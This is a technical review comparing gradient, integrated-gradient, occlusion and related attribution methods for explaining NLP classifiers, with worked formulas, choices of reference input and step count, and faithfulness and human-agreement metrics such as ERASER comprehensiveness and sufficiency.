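# How the choice of attribution method changes explanation quality: gradient, occlusion and integrated-gradient methods compared

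## Attribution methods, explanation formats and the properties used to judge them

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input by its importance to one of the model's outputs. For a text classifier, the result usually appears as a sentence with its highest-scoring words highlighted. Researchers use these highlights to look for errors and biases in models whose internal computation is too large to read directly. People deciding whether to rely on a prediction may treat the highlights as a partial account of how the model reached it.

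There are many attribution methods. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the numbers that represent each word. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, which represents the absence of content, to the actual text. Occlusion removes or masks a word and records how much the output changes. Each is a reasonable way to define a word's importance, but they can highlight different words for the same model and sentence.

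### One prediction, several explanations

In natural language inference, a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from e-SNLI, a dataset of such pairs in which people have highlighted the words that justify the label. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick." The hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the highlighted words are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". A classifier that predicts contradiction is right, but its prediction doesn't show which words it depended on. One attribution method might rank "stick" and "empty" highest and another "holds" and "walking", which would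 give a reader two different explanations of the same computation.

Such disagreement occurs in practice. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, on e-SNLI and applied six methods to it: the plain gradient, IG, a version of each multiplied by the input, and two methods that perturb the text, SHAP and LIME. For one sentence pair about shipyard workers unloading ships, no two methods gave the same four top-scoring words or word pieces, and 12 of the 13 candidates appeared in at least one method's top four.

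The model was the same throughout, so the differences must come from the methods, and some of them are systematic. Punctuation made up roughly a tenth of the top four tokens for IG, gradient multiplied by input, and IG multiplied by input. Nearly every e-SNLI input is two sentences with a full stop each, so the model was very unlikely to be using full stops to tell the labels apart. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may pick up the approximate location of a signal rather than the exact word. The plain gradient selected much the same classes of words as SHAP, LIME and the human annotators, so knowing that a method is gradient-based is a poor guide to how it will behave.

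### Tokens, embeddings, outputs and gradients

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, which can be a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of a word. For example, DistilBERT's tokenizer splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading", and each piece gets its own score.

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The base version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so a sentence pair of 20 tokens enters the network as 15,360 numbers.

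The classifier produces one raw score per class, called the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for contradiction, neutral and entailment give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the contradiction logit rises from 4 to 5, its probability rises only from 0.94 to 0.98. A word responsible for that change looks important if the method explains the logit and minor if it explains the probability. A careful comparison therefore states which output is being explained.

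The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input number changes slightly. A word such as "stick" can't be changed by a small amount, but the numbers in its embedding can, so gradient methods work on embeddings. This produces 768 rates per token, but highlighting a token requires a single score. Two common ways to condense the rates are to average them and to take their overall length (the L2 norm).

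How the scores for a token's embedding dimensions are combined into one score can affect the result more than the choice of method. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) reports a comparison on e-SNLI with BERT, using a measure of agreement with human highlights that runs from 0 to 1. The gradient multiplied by the embedding scored 0.395 with averaging and 0.651 with the L2 norm, while the plain gradient scored 0.653 with both. Multiplying by the embedding therefore appears to make the explanation much worse when scores are averaged, but makes almost no difference with the L2 norm.

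### Choosing a method and choosing a format

The attribution method determines how scores are computed, while the explanation format determines what receives a score. Discussions of "highlight explanations" often conflate the two because most methods first appeared in the single-token format. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) separate them in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* and compare three formats. The stick example can illustrate these formats, using the invented selections below.

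In the single-token format, every token gets its own score. If each word counts as one token, the eight-word premise and six-word hypothesis get 14 scores. The explanation might be "stick" and "empty-handed". The reader learns that both words mattered but not whether the model related them.

The token-pair format scores a token of the premise together with a token of the hypothesis. There are 8 × 6 = 48 such pairs. The top pair might be "stick" with "empty-handed", which expresses a relation, but it can also be a fragment, such as "a" with "empty-handed", from which a reader learns very little.

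The span-pair format joins stretches of neighbouring words, for example "holds a stick" with "empty-handed". The two short sentences allow 756 pairs of unbroken spans, so Sun and colleagues score only some of them. They treat the tokens as points in a network, with the token-pair scores as link strengths, and run the Louvain algorithm to find groups of densely linked points. Neighbouring words within a group form the spans, and each span pair's score is the average of its token-pair scores.

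The benefit of a longer unit is easier to see when a phrase carries the meaning. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a fact-checking claim that places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA. Single tokens such as "Rodney", "California" and "USA" show only the topic. The pair "USA" and "California" suggests a geographical link. Only the span pair connects "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is the step a person would want to check.

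In principle, any method can be used with any format. Sun and colleagues built all nine combinations of the three formats with IG, Shapley values and attention. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that token is added to different subsets of the others. Attention weights are the proportions in which the model mixes information from one token into another. With IG, however, moving from single tokens to pairs also changes the procedure somewhat. For single tokens, IG uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings, but for pairs the study substitutes Layer-wise Attention Attribution, which applies a similar mechanism to the attention links between tokens.

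The unit of comparison also affects how much methods seem to disagree. In the shipyard example most methods highlighted at least one token of "are standing" and at least one of "are unloading", though not the same one. When Kamp and colleagues counted a phrase as selected if any of its tokens was, much of the disagreement between methods disappeared. (Their phrases lie within one sentence and only group scores that already exist, so this is a different operation from scoring span pairs.)

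The number of highlighted tokens also affects comparisons between methods. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023), an earlier study with the same six methods, found that SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient agreed best with other methods and with people when every explanation showed a fixed number of tokens. This advantage disappeared when the number varied with the peaks in each method's scores. Some of the apparent difference between methods therefore comes from the choice of cut-off.

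### Faithfulness and plausibility

Calling one explanation better than another requires specifying the quality being compared. The literature calls measurable qualities of this kind diagnostic properties, and two matter most here. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should define and evaluate faithfulness explicitly and independently of plausibility. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a single counter-example is enough to show that almost any method is not perfectly faithful.

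In the stick example, an explanation could satisfy readers and still be inaccurate. Suppose the classifier has learned from its training data that hypotheses containing "empty" are usually contradictions, and that it ignores the premise. Highlighting "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" would satisfy nearly every reader, but it would describe a comparison the model never made. The accurate explanation would highlight only "empty", even though it would look thin.

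Readers cannot be expected to catch this by inspection, since they do not see the computation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that readers judge an explanation by how well it fits their own prior knowledge of the correct steps, whether or not the model is correct. According to Sun, the practical danger is that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation gives users unjustified confidence and hides how the model fails.

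The usual proxy for plausibility is agreement with human annotations, measured as the overlap between the top-scored tokens and the words people marked as reasons. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes how e-SNLI annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and highlighted the words they considered essential to explain the label. They did this without seeing a model, so high agreement is weak evidence about the model. It does show that an explanation resembles human reasoning about the sentence pair, which may help a reader follow it.

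Testing faithfulness requires changing the input. Researchers mask the top-scored tokens and check how much the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those tokens and check how close the prediction stays to the original (sufficiency). Atanasova and colleagues found that high faithfulness scores did not necessarily go with high human agreement, or the reverse, and concluded that the two are separate properties.

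### What the two central studies leave out

If two explanations of the same prediction differ in quality, is the difference due to the attribution method or the explanation format? And is any one method best on every property?

Published studies disagree about which attribution method is best. Atanasova and colleagues concluded in 2020 that gradient methods performed best across their tasks and models. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of method significantly affects most properties but that no method consistently excels on all of them. Kamp and colleagues point out that results directly contradict each other on agreement with human annotations alone. A 2022 study of misogyny detection by Attanasio and colleagues favoured perturbation methods over gradient methods, while the 2020 results tended to favour gradient methods.

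One reason the two central studies are hard to reconcile is that each lacks part of the comparison.

| | Atanasova and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | yes | no |
| Gradient multiplied by the embedding | yes | no |
| Integrated gradients | no | yes |
| Single-token occlusion | yes | no |
| Shapley values | yes | yes |
| Other methods | LIME, Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient) | attention |
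| Formats | single tokens | single tokens, token pairs, span pairs |
| Tasks | inference, film reviews, tweets | inference, fact-checking |
| Models | BERT and two older network types | BERT and BART |

Neither study compares all three of gradients, IG and occlusion. Only the later study varies the explanation format, and its format comparison omits the plain gradient and single-token occlusion.

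The two studies also measure only partly overlapping sets of properties. Both measure faithfulness and agreement with human annotations. Atanasova and colleagues also test whether the scores indicate how confident the model is. Their two consistency tests measure whether models that process an input similarly receive similar explanations for it, and whether inputs that a model processes similarly receive similar explanations. Sun and colleagues add simulatability, which is how far the explanations help a second model reproduce the original model's predictions, and complexity, which is how evenly the scores are spread over the units.

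It is not safe to conclude that gradients beat IG, even if gradients beat Shapley values in one study and Shapley values beat IG in the other. The studies approximate Shapley values by different procedures. They also measure faithfulness differently, even where both use BERT on the inference task. The earlier study tracks how far the classifier's performance falls as more tokens are removed, while the later one counts changed predictions. Kamp and colleagues run the plain gradient and IG on the same model, but they leave out occlusion and measure how well the methods agree with each other and with people, rather than faithfulness.

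## Computing gradient, integrated-gradient and occlusion scores

Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion all measure how a model's output responds to changes in the input. They differ in the size of the change and in how many tokens change at once.

In the formulas below, f is the output to explain (such as the logit for "contradiction"), x is the actual input and r is the reference input. For simplicity, each token is a single number, xᵢ, rather than a whole embedding.

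### Formulas and costs

The plain gradient is the simplest of these methods. Studies of text usually credit it to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who used it on image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). The score for token i is the derivative of the output with respect to that token:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Computing gradient scores takes two passes through the model. A forward pass produces the output, and a backward pass computes the derivatives of that output with respect to all the embeddings at once. The number of passes is therefore the same for a tweet and a long review.

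Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

gradient times inputᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input follows a practice from linear models, where people multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the gradient as the natural counterpart of a coefficient in a deep network. Once the gradient has been computed, the multiplication needs no extra passes through the network.

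The same paper introduced IG, because a gradient can be zero for an input that clearly matters. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without x. IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the reference input to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dt

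Here t is the fraction of the route covered so far. Computers approximate the integral with a Riemann sum, which replaces it with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(r + (k/m)(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

To approximate integrated gradients, one chooses a reference input, places m points on the straight line from it to the actual input, computes the gradient at each point, averages the gradients, and multiplies by the difference between input and reference. This takes m forward and m backward passes. With a single step and a zero reference, the only point is the input itself, so the formula reduces to gradient times input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out.

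IG scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the reference:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(r)

Integrated-gradient scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change. If the scores computed with the Riemann sum don't add up to this difference, the number of steps, m, is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, and they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model.

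Occlusion goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, who covered patches of an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014). For text, the score is the drop in output when a replacement takes the place of one token:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes how to compute occlusion scores. The model runs once on the full text and once more for each token, with only that token removed or masked. The token's score is the difference between the two outputs. A text of n tokens therefore needs n + 1 forward passes. Occlusion needs no gradients, so it also works on a model that returns only its outputs.

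| Method | Change to the input | Passes | Passes for 20 tokens and 50 IG steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | very small | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| IG | all tokens move together from the reference | m forward, m backward | 100 |
| Occlusion | one token disappears | n + 1 forward | 21 |

IG needs more passes than occlusion for short texts but fewer for long ones. The film reviews that Atanasova and colleagues used average about 835 tokens. At that length, occlusion needs 836 passes, while IG with 50 steps still needs 100.

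Shapley values extend occlusion to every possible context. The exact computation starts from the reference input, adds the real tokens one at a time, and averages each token's effect on the output over all possible orders. The 14 words of the stick example have 16,384 subsets and about 87 billion orders, so implementations approximate the average by sampling orders. Each sampled order takes about one pass per token. Shapley values also satisfy completeness.

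Attention scores come from the weights that a transformer such as BERT computes during its forward pass, not from a change in the output. A token's score is commonly the average weight that other tokens place on it, which takes one pass to compute. But layers mix information from different tokens, so a weight in a late layer no longer corresponds to one input word. Attention rollout, a refinement in the Bau Lab notes, multiplies the weights through the layers to trace them back to the input, assuming that the mixing is linear.

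### Where the methods agree and where they differ

For a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ everywhere, so gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ. IG averages this constant gradient and gives wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this formula to compute IG for a linear classifier without numerical integration. Occlusion changes only the i-th term of the sum, so it also gives wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). With a zero reference, all three scores equal wᵢxᵢ, so any disagreement between the methods at that reference must come from the model's nonlinearity.

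A small nonlinear model shows how large the disagreement can be. It has four tokens and this output:

f = min(1, a + b) + 0.4 × min(1, 2c) + 0.2d

All four inputs are 1 and the reference input is all zeros. The output is 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, and the reference output is 0. Tokens a and b provide the same evidence, and either one is enough to reach the maximum of 1. Token c reaches its maximum effect at half its actual value. Token d has a small linear effect.

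| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The gradient gives c a score of zero because the term min(1, 2c) is saturated at c = 1, where slightly reducing c doesn't change it. Occlusion sets c to 0 and so measures its full effect of 0.4. IG gives the same score because the derivative with respect to c is 0.8 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, which averages to 0.4.

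The zeros for a and b come from redundancy. When occlusion removes either token, the other keeps min(1, a + b) at 1, so the output stays at 1.6. Removing both would lower the output by 1, more than any other change in the example, but single-token occlusion never does this. The gradient is also zero because a + b is 2, and a small reduction still leaves it above 1. IG lowers a and b together, so a + b is below 1 for the first half of its path. The derivative for each token is 1 there, which gives each a score of 0.5.

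Someone looking only at the gradient would conclude that d, the least influential token, was the only one that mattered. Occlusion would correctly rank c above d but miss the evidence responsible for most of the output. Natural text contains plenty of redundancy. If a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", for example, removing one of the words may change nothing.

Occlusion can also give too much credit. Suppose the model's output depends on two tokens occurring together, as when "stick" in the premise supports a contradiction only if the hypothesis contains "empty-handed". The simplest such model is f = xy, with both inputs at 1 and a zero reference. Removing either factor takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. Along the IG path, both factors equal t as t goes from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to each factor is therefore t, which averages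 to 0.5, so the two IG scores add up to the output of 1. Occlusion scores measure the effect of removing a single token and cannot be read as shares of the output.

IG's way of dividing credit is not the only defensible one. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero. IG gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is always the smaller number on the straight path from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Occlusion gives each input 1, since setting either to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the IG and Shapley results somewhat subjective.

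### Choosing the reference input

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of this kind depends on choices that users rarely see, and that studies should report these choices. For IG, the reference input is the most obvious such choice.

IG scores describe a difference from the reference, so changing the reference changes what they explain. Suppose the four-token example used an average input of 0.5 for each token instead of zero. The output for that reference is already 1.5, because a + b and 2c are both 1. Only d still affects the output between 0.5 and 1, so IG now gives (0, 0, 0, 0.1), as does occlusion with 0.5 as the replacement. The scores still satisfy completeness, since they add up to 1.6 − 1.5, but they explain why this input scores higher than an average one rather than where the 1.6 comes from.

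Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that contains no signal and produces an output near zero. For images they use a black image. For text they use all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that a zero embedding is not a valid input for a text model, since no word has one.

Three alternatives are common in work on text. The first is a padding token, which normally fills the unused space after a short text. The second is a mask token, which stands for a missing word in models such as BERT that learn by predicting masked words. The third is an average embedding, which represents a typical token. The reference usually keeps the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so these markers receive no score.

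Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, prefer mask tokens to padding tokens as the reference input because masks bring the model's output closer to neutral. With 10 tokens, the output was 0.48 for masks and 0.97 for padding. With 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding.

A neutral output does not guarantee better explanations, though. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tested all four references on a version of the language model RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. Their texts came from tweets, film reviews and personal stories. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differed only slightly between references, but the mask was consistently the worst, and the difference was statistically significant. Zero, padding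 and average embeddings did about equally well. Yet the mask had the smallest completeness error, so passing the completeness check is weak evidence that the reference was a good choice.

Models that generate text from left to right have worse options for a reference input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding as its reference because masked tokens appeared throughout its model's training. Most left-to-right models have no mask token, and the paper argues that they never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information.

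*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters. It ran IG from a zero reference with 20 steps on several generative models and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell as padding replaced the top-scored tokens. On narrative passages with a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, IG scored 0.77 and gradient times input 1.32, where higher is better and a random ranking scored 0.34. The paper suggests that some tokens attract a large share of attention near the zero reference regardless of their content, which distorts the gradients there. With so few steps, some of the gap could also be integration error. The two methods were practically tied on the Qwen and Gemma models.

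Another limitation of zero references is that a feature with a value of zero always gets a score of zero. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* explains classifiers whose input features are about 87% zeros. It uses the average of 100 training examples as the reference, so the absence of a feature can count as evidence.

Averaging the results over many references makes the scores less dependent on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes methods that do this, including Expected Gradients, which samples references from the training data. Averaging multiplies the computation if each reference needs its own path.

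Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, avoid the extra computation by taking their references from the straight line between the original reference and the input. They prove that averaging over these references is the same as running IG once with a different weight for each gradient. If the references are spread evenly, the weight is t, the fraction of the way from the original reference to the input, so gradients near the original reference count least. Under their model of random gradient noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third of that of ordinary IG, and simulations with three small functions confirmed this.

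But the scores shrink too. On a linear function every score halves, so the noise relative to the score rises by about 15%. In the four-token example this variant gives (0.125, 0.125, 0.1, 0.1), so c and d get the same score and the total is 0.45 instead of 1.6. Kamalov and colleagues did not test this variant on text.

### Paths that stay near real words

IG collects gradients along a straight line between two embeddings, but most points on that line do not correspond to any word, so they are inputs the model has never processed. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed a bent path whose intermediate points lie close to actual words. Their method, DIG, did better than IG on several sentiment datasets in automatic tests and human evaluations.

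Sinha Roy and Kundu argue that DIG's points can be unevenly spaced and can stray far from both ends of the path. Their variant, UDIG, first places evenly spaced points on the straight line. For each point, it finds the nearest words and selects one as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor so that every embedding number moves in only one direction from its reference value to its actual value, as the Riemann sum requires.

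The comparison applied gradient, integrated-gradient and occlusion methods to BERT and DistilBERT, using film-review data. The tests either masked the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores or kept only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction when the top tokens are masked, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better.

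| Dataset and model | Comprehensiveness: IG / DIG / UDIG | Sufficiency: IG / DIG / UDIG |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.248 / 0.301 / 0.389 | 0.275 / 0.238 / 0.165 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.237 / 0.293 / 0.293 | 0.396 / 0.371 / 0.342 |
| IMDb, DistilBERT | 0.209 / 0.218 / 0.365 | 0.166 / 0.174 / 0.133 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.145 / 0.141 / 0.191 | 0.357 / 0.321 / 0.314 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 / 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.190 / 0.193 / 0.191 |
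| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 / 0.233 / 0.280 | 0.401 / 0.416 / 0.409 |

UDIG has the best comprehensiveness in every row, with one tie. On sufficiency, plain IG is slightly ahead on both Rotten Tomatoes models. UDIG also starts from the mask token, whereas DIG starts from padding, so some of UDIG's gain over DIG may come from the reference rather than the path.

Integration is also less accurate along the bent paths. UDIG's median completeness error was between 15% and 31%, depending on the model and dataset, and DIG's ranged from 30% to 110%. Sundararajan and colleagues treated 5% as acceptable for ordinary IG. UDIG's scores may still rank tokens well, but their sizes don't reliably measure each token's share of the output. UDIG is slower than the other two because it searches for nearby words.

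Another variant, Sequential IG, moves one word at a time from the reference while keeping the other words at their actual values. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it improved on ordinary IG only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 seconds for ordinary IG.

Sequential IG varies only one token at a time, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus, a token's scores summed over the embedding equal the output with the token minus the output without it. This is also the occlusion score for the same replacement. If the study summed the scores in this way, it was in effect comparing IG with occlusion, which would have given the same scores as Sequential IG with only n + 1 forward passes.

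### Number of steps

The four-token example also shows the effect of a coarse Riemann sum. With five steps, only two of the five points lie in the first half of the path, so IG gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.32, 0.2). The total, 1.32, is 17.5% too low. With 25 steps, the total is 1.544, or 3.5% too low. The token ranking is already correct with five steps, so the extra steps improve only the sizes of the scores.

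Aghababaei and colleagues saw the same pattern on real texts. When they varied the number of steps from 50 to 1,000, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves were almost identical. The completeness error kept falling until about 300 steps, most noticeably for short texts. Fifty steps may therefore be enough to pick out the top tokens, but a claim such as "this word accounts for 40% of the output" needs a completeness check.

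### What replaces an occluded token

Occlusion needs a replacement for the missing token, but no integration path. Atanasova and colleagues use zeros. Others use the mask token or delete the word. Deletion also shifts the position of everything after the word.

The choice of replacement affects what an occlusion score means. In "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", masking "stick" hides what the adult is holding. Deleting it makes the sentence ungrammatical, which may account for part of any drop in the output. Substituting "rope" leaves a natural sentence that still contradicts "empty-handed", so the score for "stick" should be close to zero. A low score would mean that this particular object doesn't matter, even if holding something does.

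*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes occlusion and ReAgent in its tests of generative models. Occlusion masks or replaces tokens, while ReAgent replaces each token with plausible alternatives. Both measure the resulting change in a target such as the log-probability of the next token. According to the paper, results depend on how the tokens are removed, and comparisons should use identical changes to the input.

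### Which output to explain

The scores also depend on whether f is a logit or a probability. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability, while Sarpong and Commey treat the logit as the standard target for multiclass classifiers.

For a classifier with two classes and a single logit, computing scores on the probability p instead of the logit doesn't change the order of gradient or signed occlusion scores. The switch multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 when p is 0.98. Signed occlusion scores keep their order because p always rises with the logit. The order of IG scores can change because p(1 − p) varies along the path. This factor is largest where p is 0.5, so IG on the probability gives most weight to the part of the path where p is close to 0.5.

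With three classes, as in natural language inference, the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability can change the ranking of words under every method. A word can raise the probability of "contradiction" without affecting the "contradiction" logit, by lowering the logit for "entailment".

Each method also requires choosing which class to explain. Explaining the predicted class shows why the model gave its answer, while explaining the gold class, the dataset's correct answer, shows what supported that answer even if the model predicted another. Atanasova and colleagues use the gold class when they measure agreement with human annotations, which makes sense because the annotators were justifying that label. For an accurate model, the two classes are usually the same. Their BERT classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.89 on e-SNLI. Their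 LSTM, an older type of network, reached only 0.57 on film reviews, so many of its gold-class explanations are for a class it did not predict.

### Signs and embedding dimensions

A negative score means that a token counted against the output. If the four-token model had a fifth token e that contributed −0.3e, IG would give it a score of −0.3. Token e would then rank last by signed score but fourth by absolute value, ahead of d. A signed ranking orders tokens by how much they supported the output, while an absolute ranking orders them by how much they affected it in either direction.

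Researchers sometimes use both absolute and signed scores in the same study. Aghababaei and colleagues rank words by absolute value in their comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. When they display explanations, they set to zero any score whose sign conflicts with the overall prediction, because they expect such scores to confuse readers. This makes the display easier to read but hides the evidence against the prediction.

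The last step is to combine the scores for a token's embedding dimensions into one score for the token. If an embedding has four dimensions with scores of (3, −3, 1, −1), their average is 0, while their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is √20, or about 4.47. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of ways to detect and control concepts in language models, adds up the absolute values instead, which gives 8. The choice of method can therefore make the same token seem irrelevant or highly important, even when the model and gradients are unchanged.

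For gradient times input and IG, a summed or averaged score of zero means that the token's positive and negative contributions cancel, leaving no net contribution. Only the plain sum preserves completeness, though the average ranks tokens in the same order. The L2 norm discards the signs and measures the overall size of the scores across the token's dimensions. For the plain gradient, the average describes how the output would change if every number in the embedding rose by the same small amount, so a zero does not mean that the token's net contribution is zero.

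Atanasova and colleagues found the L2 norm clearly better than averaging for gradient times input, and suggest that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between tokens. Occlusion avoids this problem because removing a whole token produces a single change in the output.

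## Measuring sufficiency, comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations

Gradients, IG and occlusion rank the four tokens of the small example in three different orders. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with human annotations are three measures for judging which order is best. Each has several versions, and the choice of version can determine which method scores best.

### The definitions in ERASER

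DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and defined two faithfulness measures to go with them. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class on the full text x. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top-scored tokens)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(the top-scored tokens alone)

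The class stays fixed, even if the model would predict a different one for the shortened text. Suppose a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 in the stick example. If the probability falls to 0.40 without "stick" and "empty-handed", comprehensiveness is 0.55. If those two words alone give a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the removed words. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score is better, since it means the prediction hardly changed without the other words.

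Both measures need a cut-off, because an attribution method gives every token a score and doesn't specify how many belong to the explanation. One option in ERASER is to take as many tokens as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to average over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

average comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without the top tokens up to cut-off k)], for k = 0 to 5

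The divisor is six rather than five, presumably because k = 0 stands for the intact text, where the difference is zero. Average sufficiency works the same way. These averages are often called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve".

The same percentage covers fewer tokens in a short text than in a long one. In a sentence pair of 27 tokens, the top 1% is less than one token and the top 10% is about three. In a film review of 835 tokens, the top 1% is about 8 tokens and the top 10% is about 84. Three of the five cut-offs are at 10% or below, so the average depends heavily on the first few tokens of the ranking.

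A score is hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues tested attention, the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Average sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.583 for attention, 0.472 for the gradient, 0.389 for LIME and 0.487 for a random ranking. The tokens that attention ranked highest therefore preserved the prediction less well than randomly chosen tokens.

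Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can both be negative. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, LIME had a sufficiency of −0.079, so the model was on average more confident when given only LIME's top tokens than when given the whole text.

### Two variants: classifier performance and changed predictions

Atanasova and colleagues measure the classifier's performance instead of its confidence. They mask tokens in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%, starting with the highest-scored, and compute the classifier's F1 score on the whole test set at each step. They measure faithfulness by the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better, because it means performance falls soon after the top tokens are masked. If F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at the first step and stays there, the area is 33 on their scale of 0 to 100. If it falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3, the area is 60.

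Atanasova and colleagues describe their measure as an estimate of sufficiency, but it removes the top tokens, which is what DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness. The printed equation also gives the area under the *drop* in performance, so higher values would be better, but according to the caption of the results table, lower values are better. The caption must be right, because otherwise a random ranking (56.05 for BERT on e-SNLI) would beat gradient times input with the L2 norm (37.05).

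F1 compares the model's predictions with the correct labels, so masking the tokens that caused a misclassification can correct it and raise F1. The attribution method then looks worse, although it found the tokens that mattered. This should have little effect on the results for BERT, which is usually right on e-SNLI, but it could matter for the much less accurate LSTM on film reviews.

To measure comprehensiveness, Sun and colleagues replace the top tokens with mask tokens and record a 1 if the predicted class changes and a 0 if it doesn't. To measure sufficiency, they instead mask everything except the top tokens. They then average over cut-offs and inputs. Because their formats contain different numbers of tokens, they count the distinct tokens in the top three span pairs and remove or keep that many for every method.

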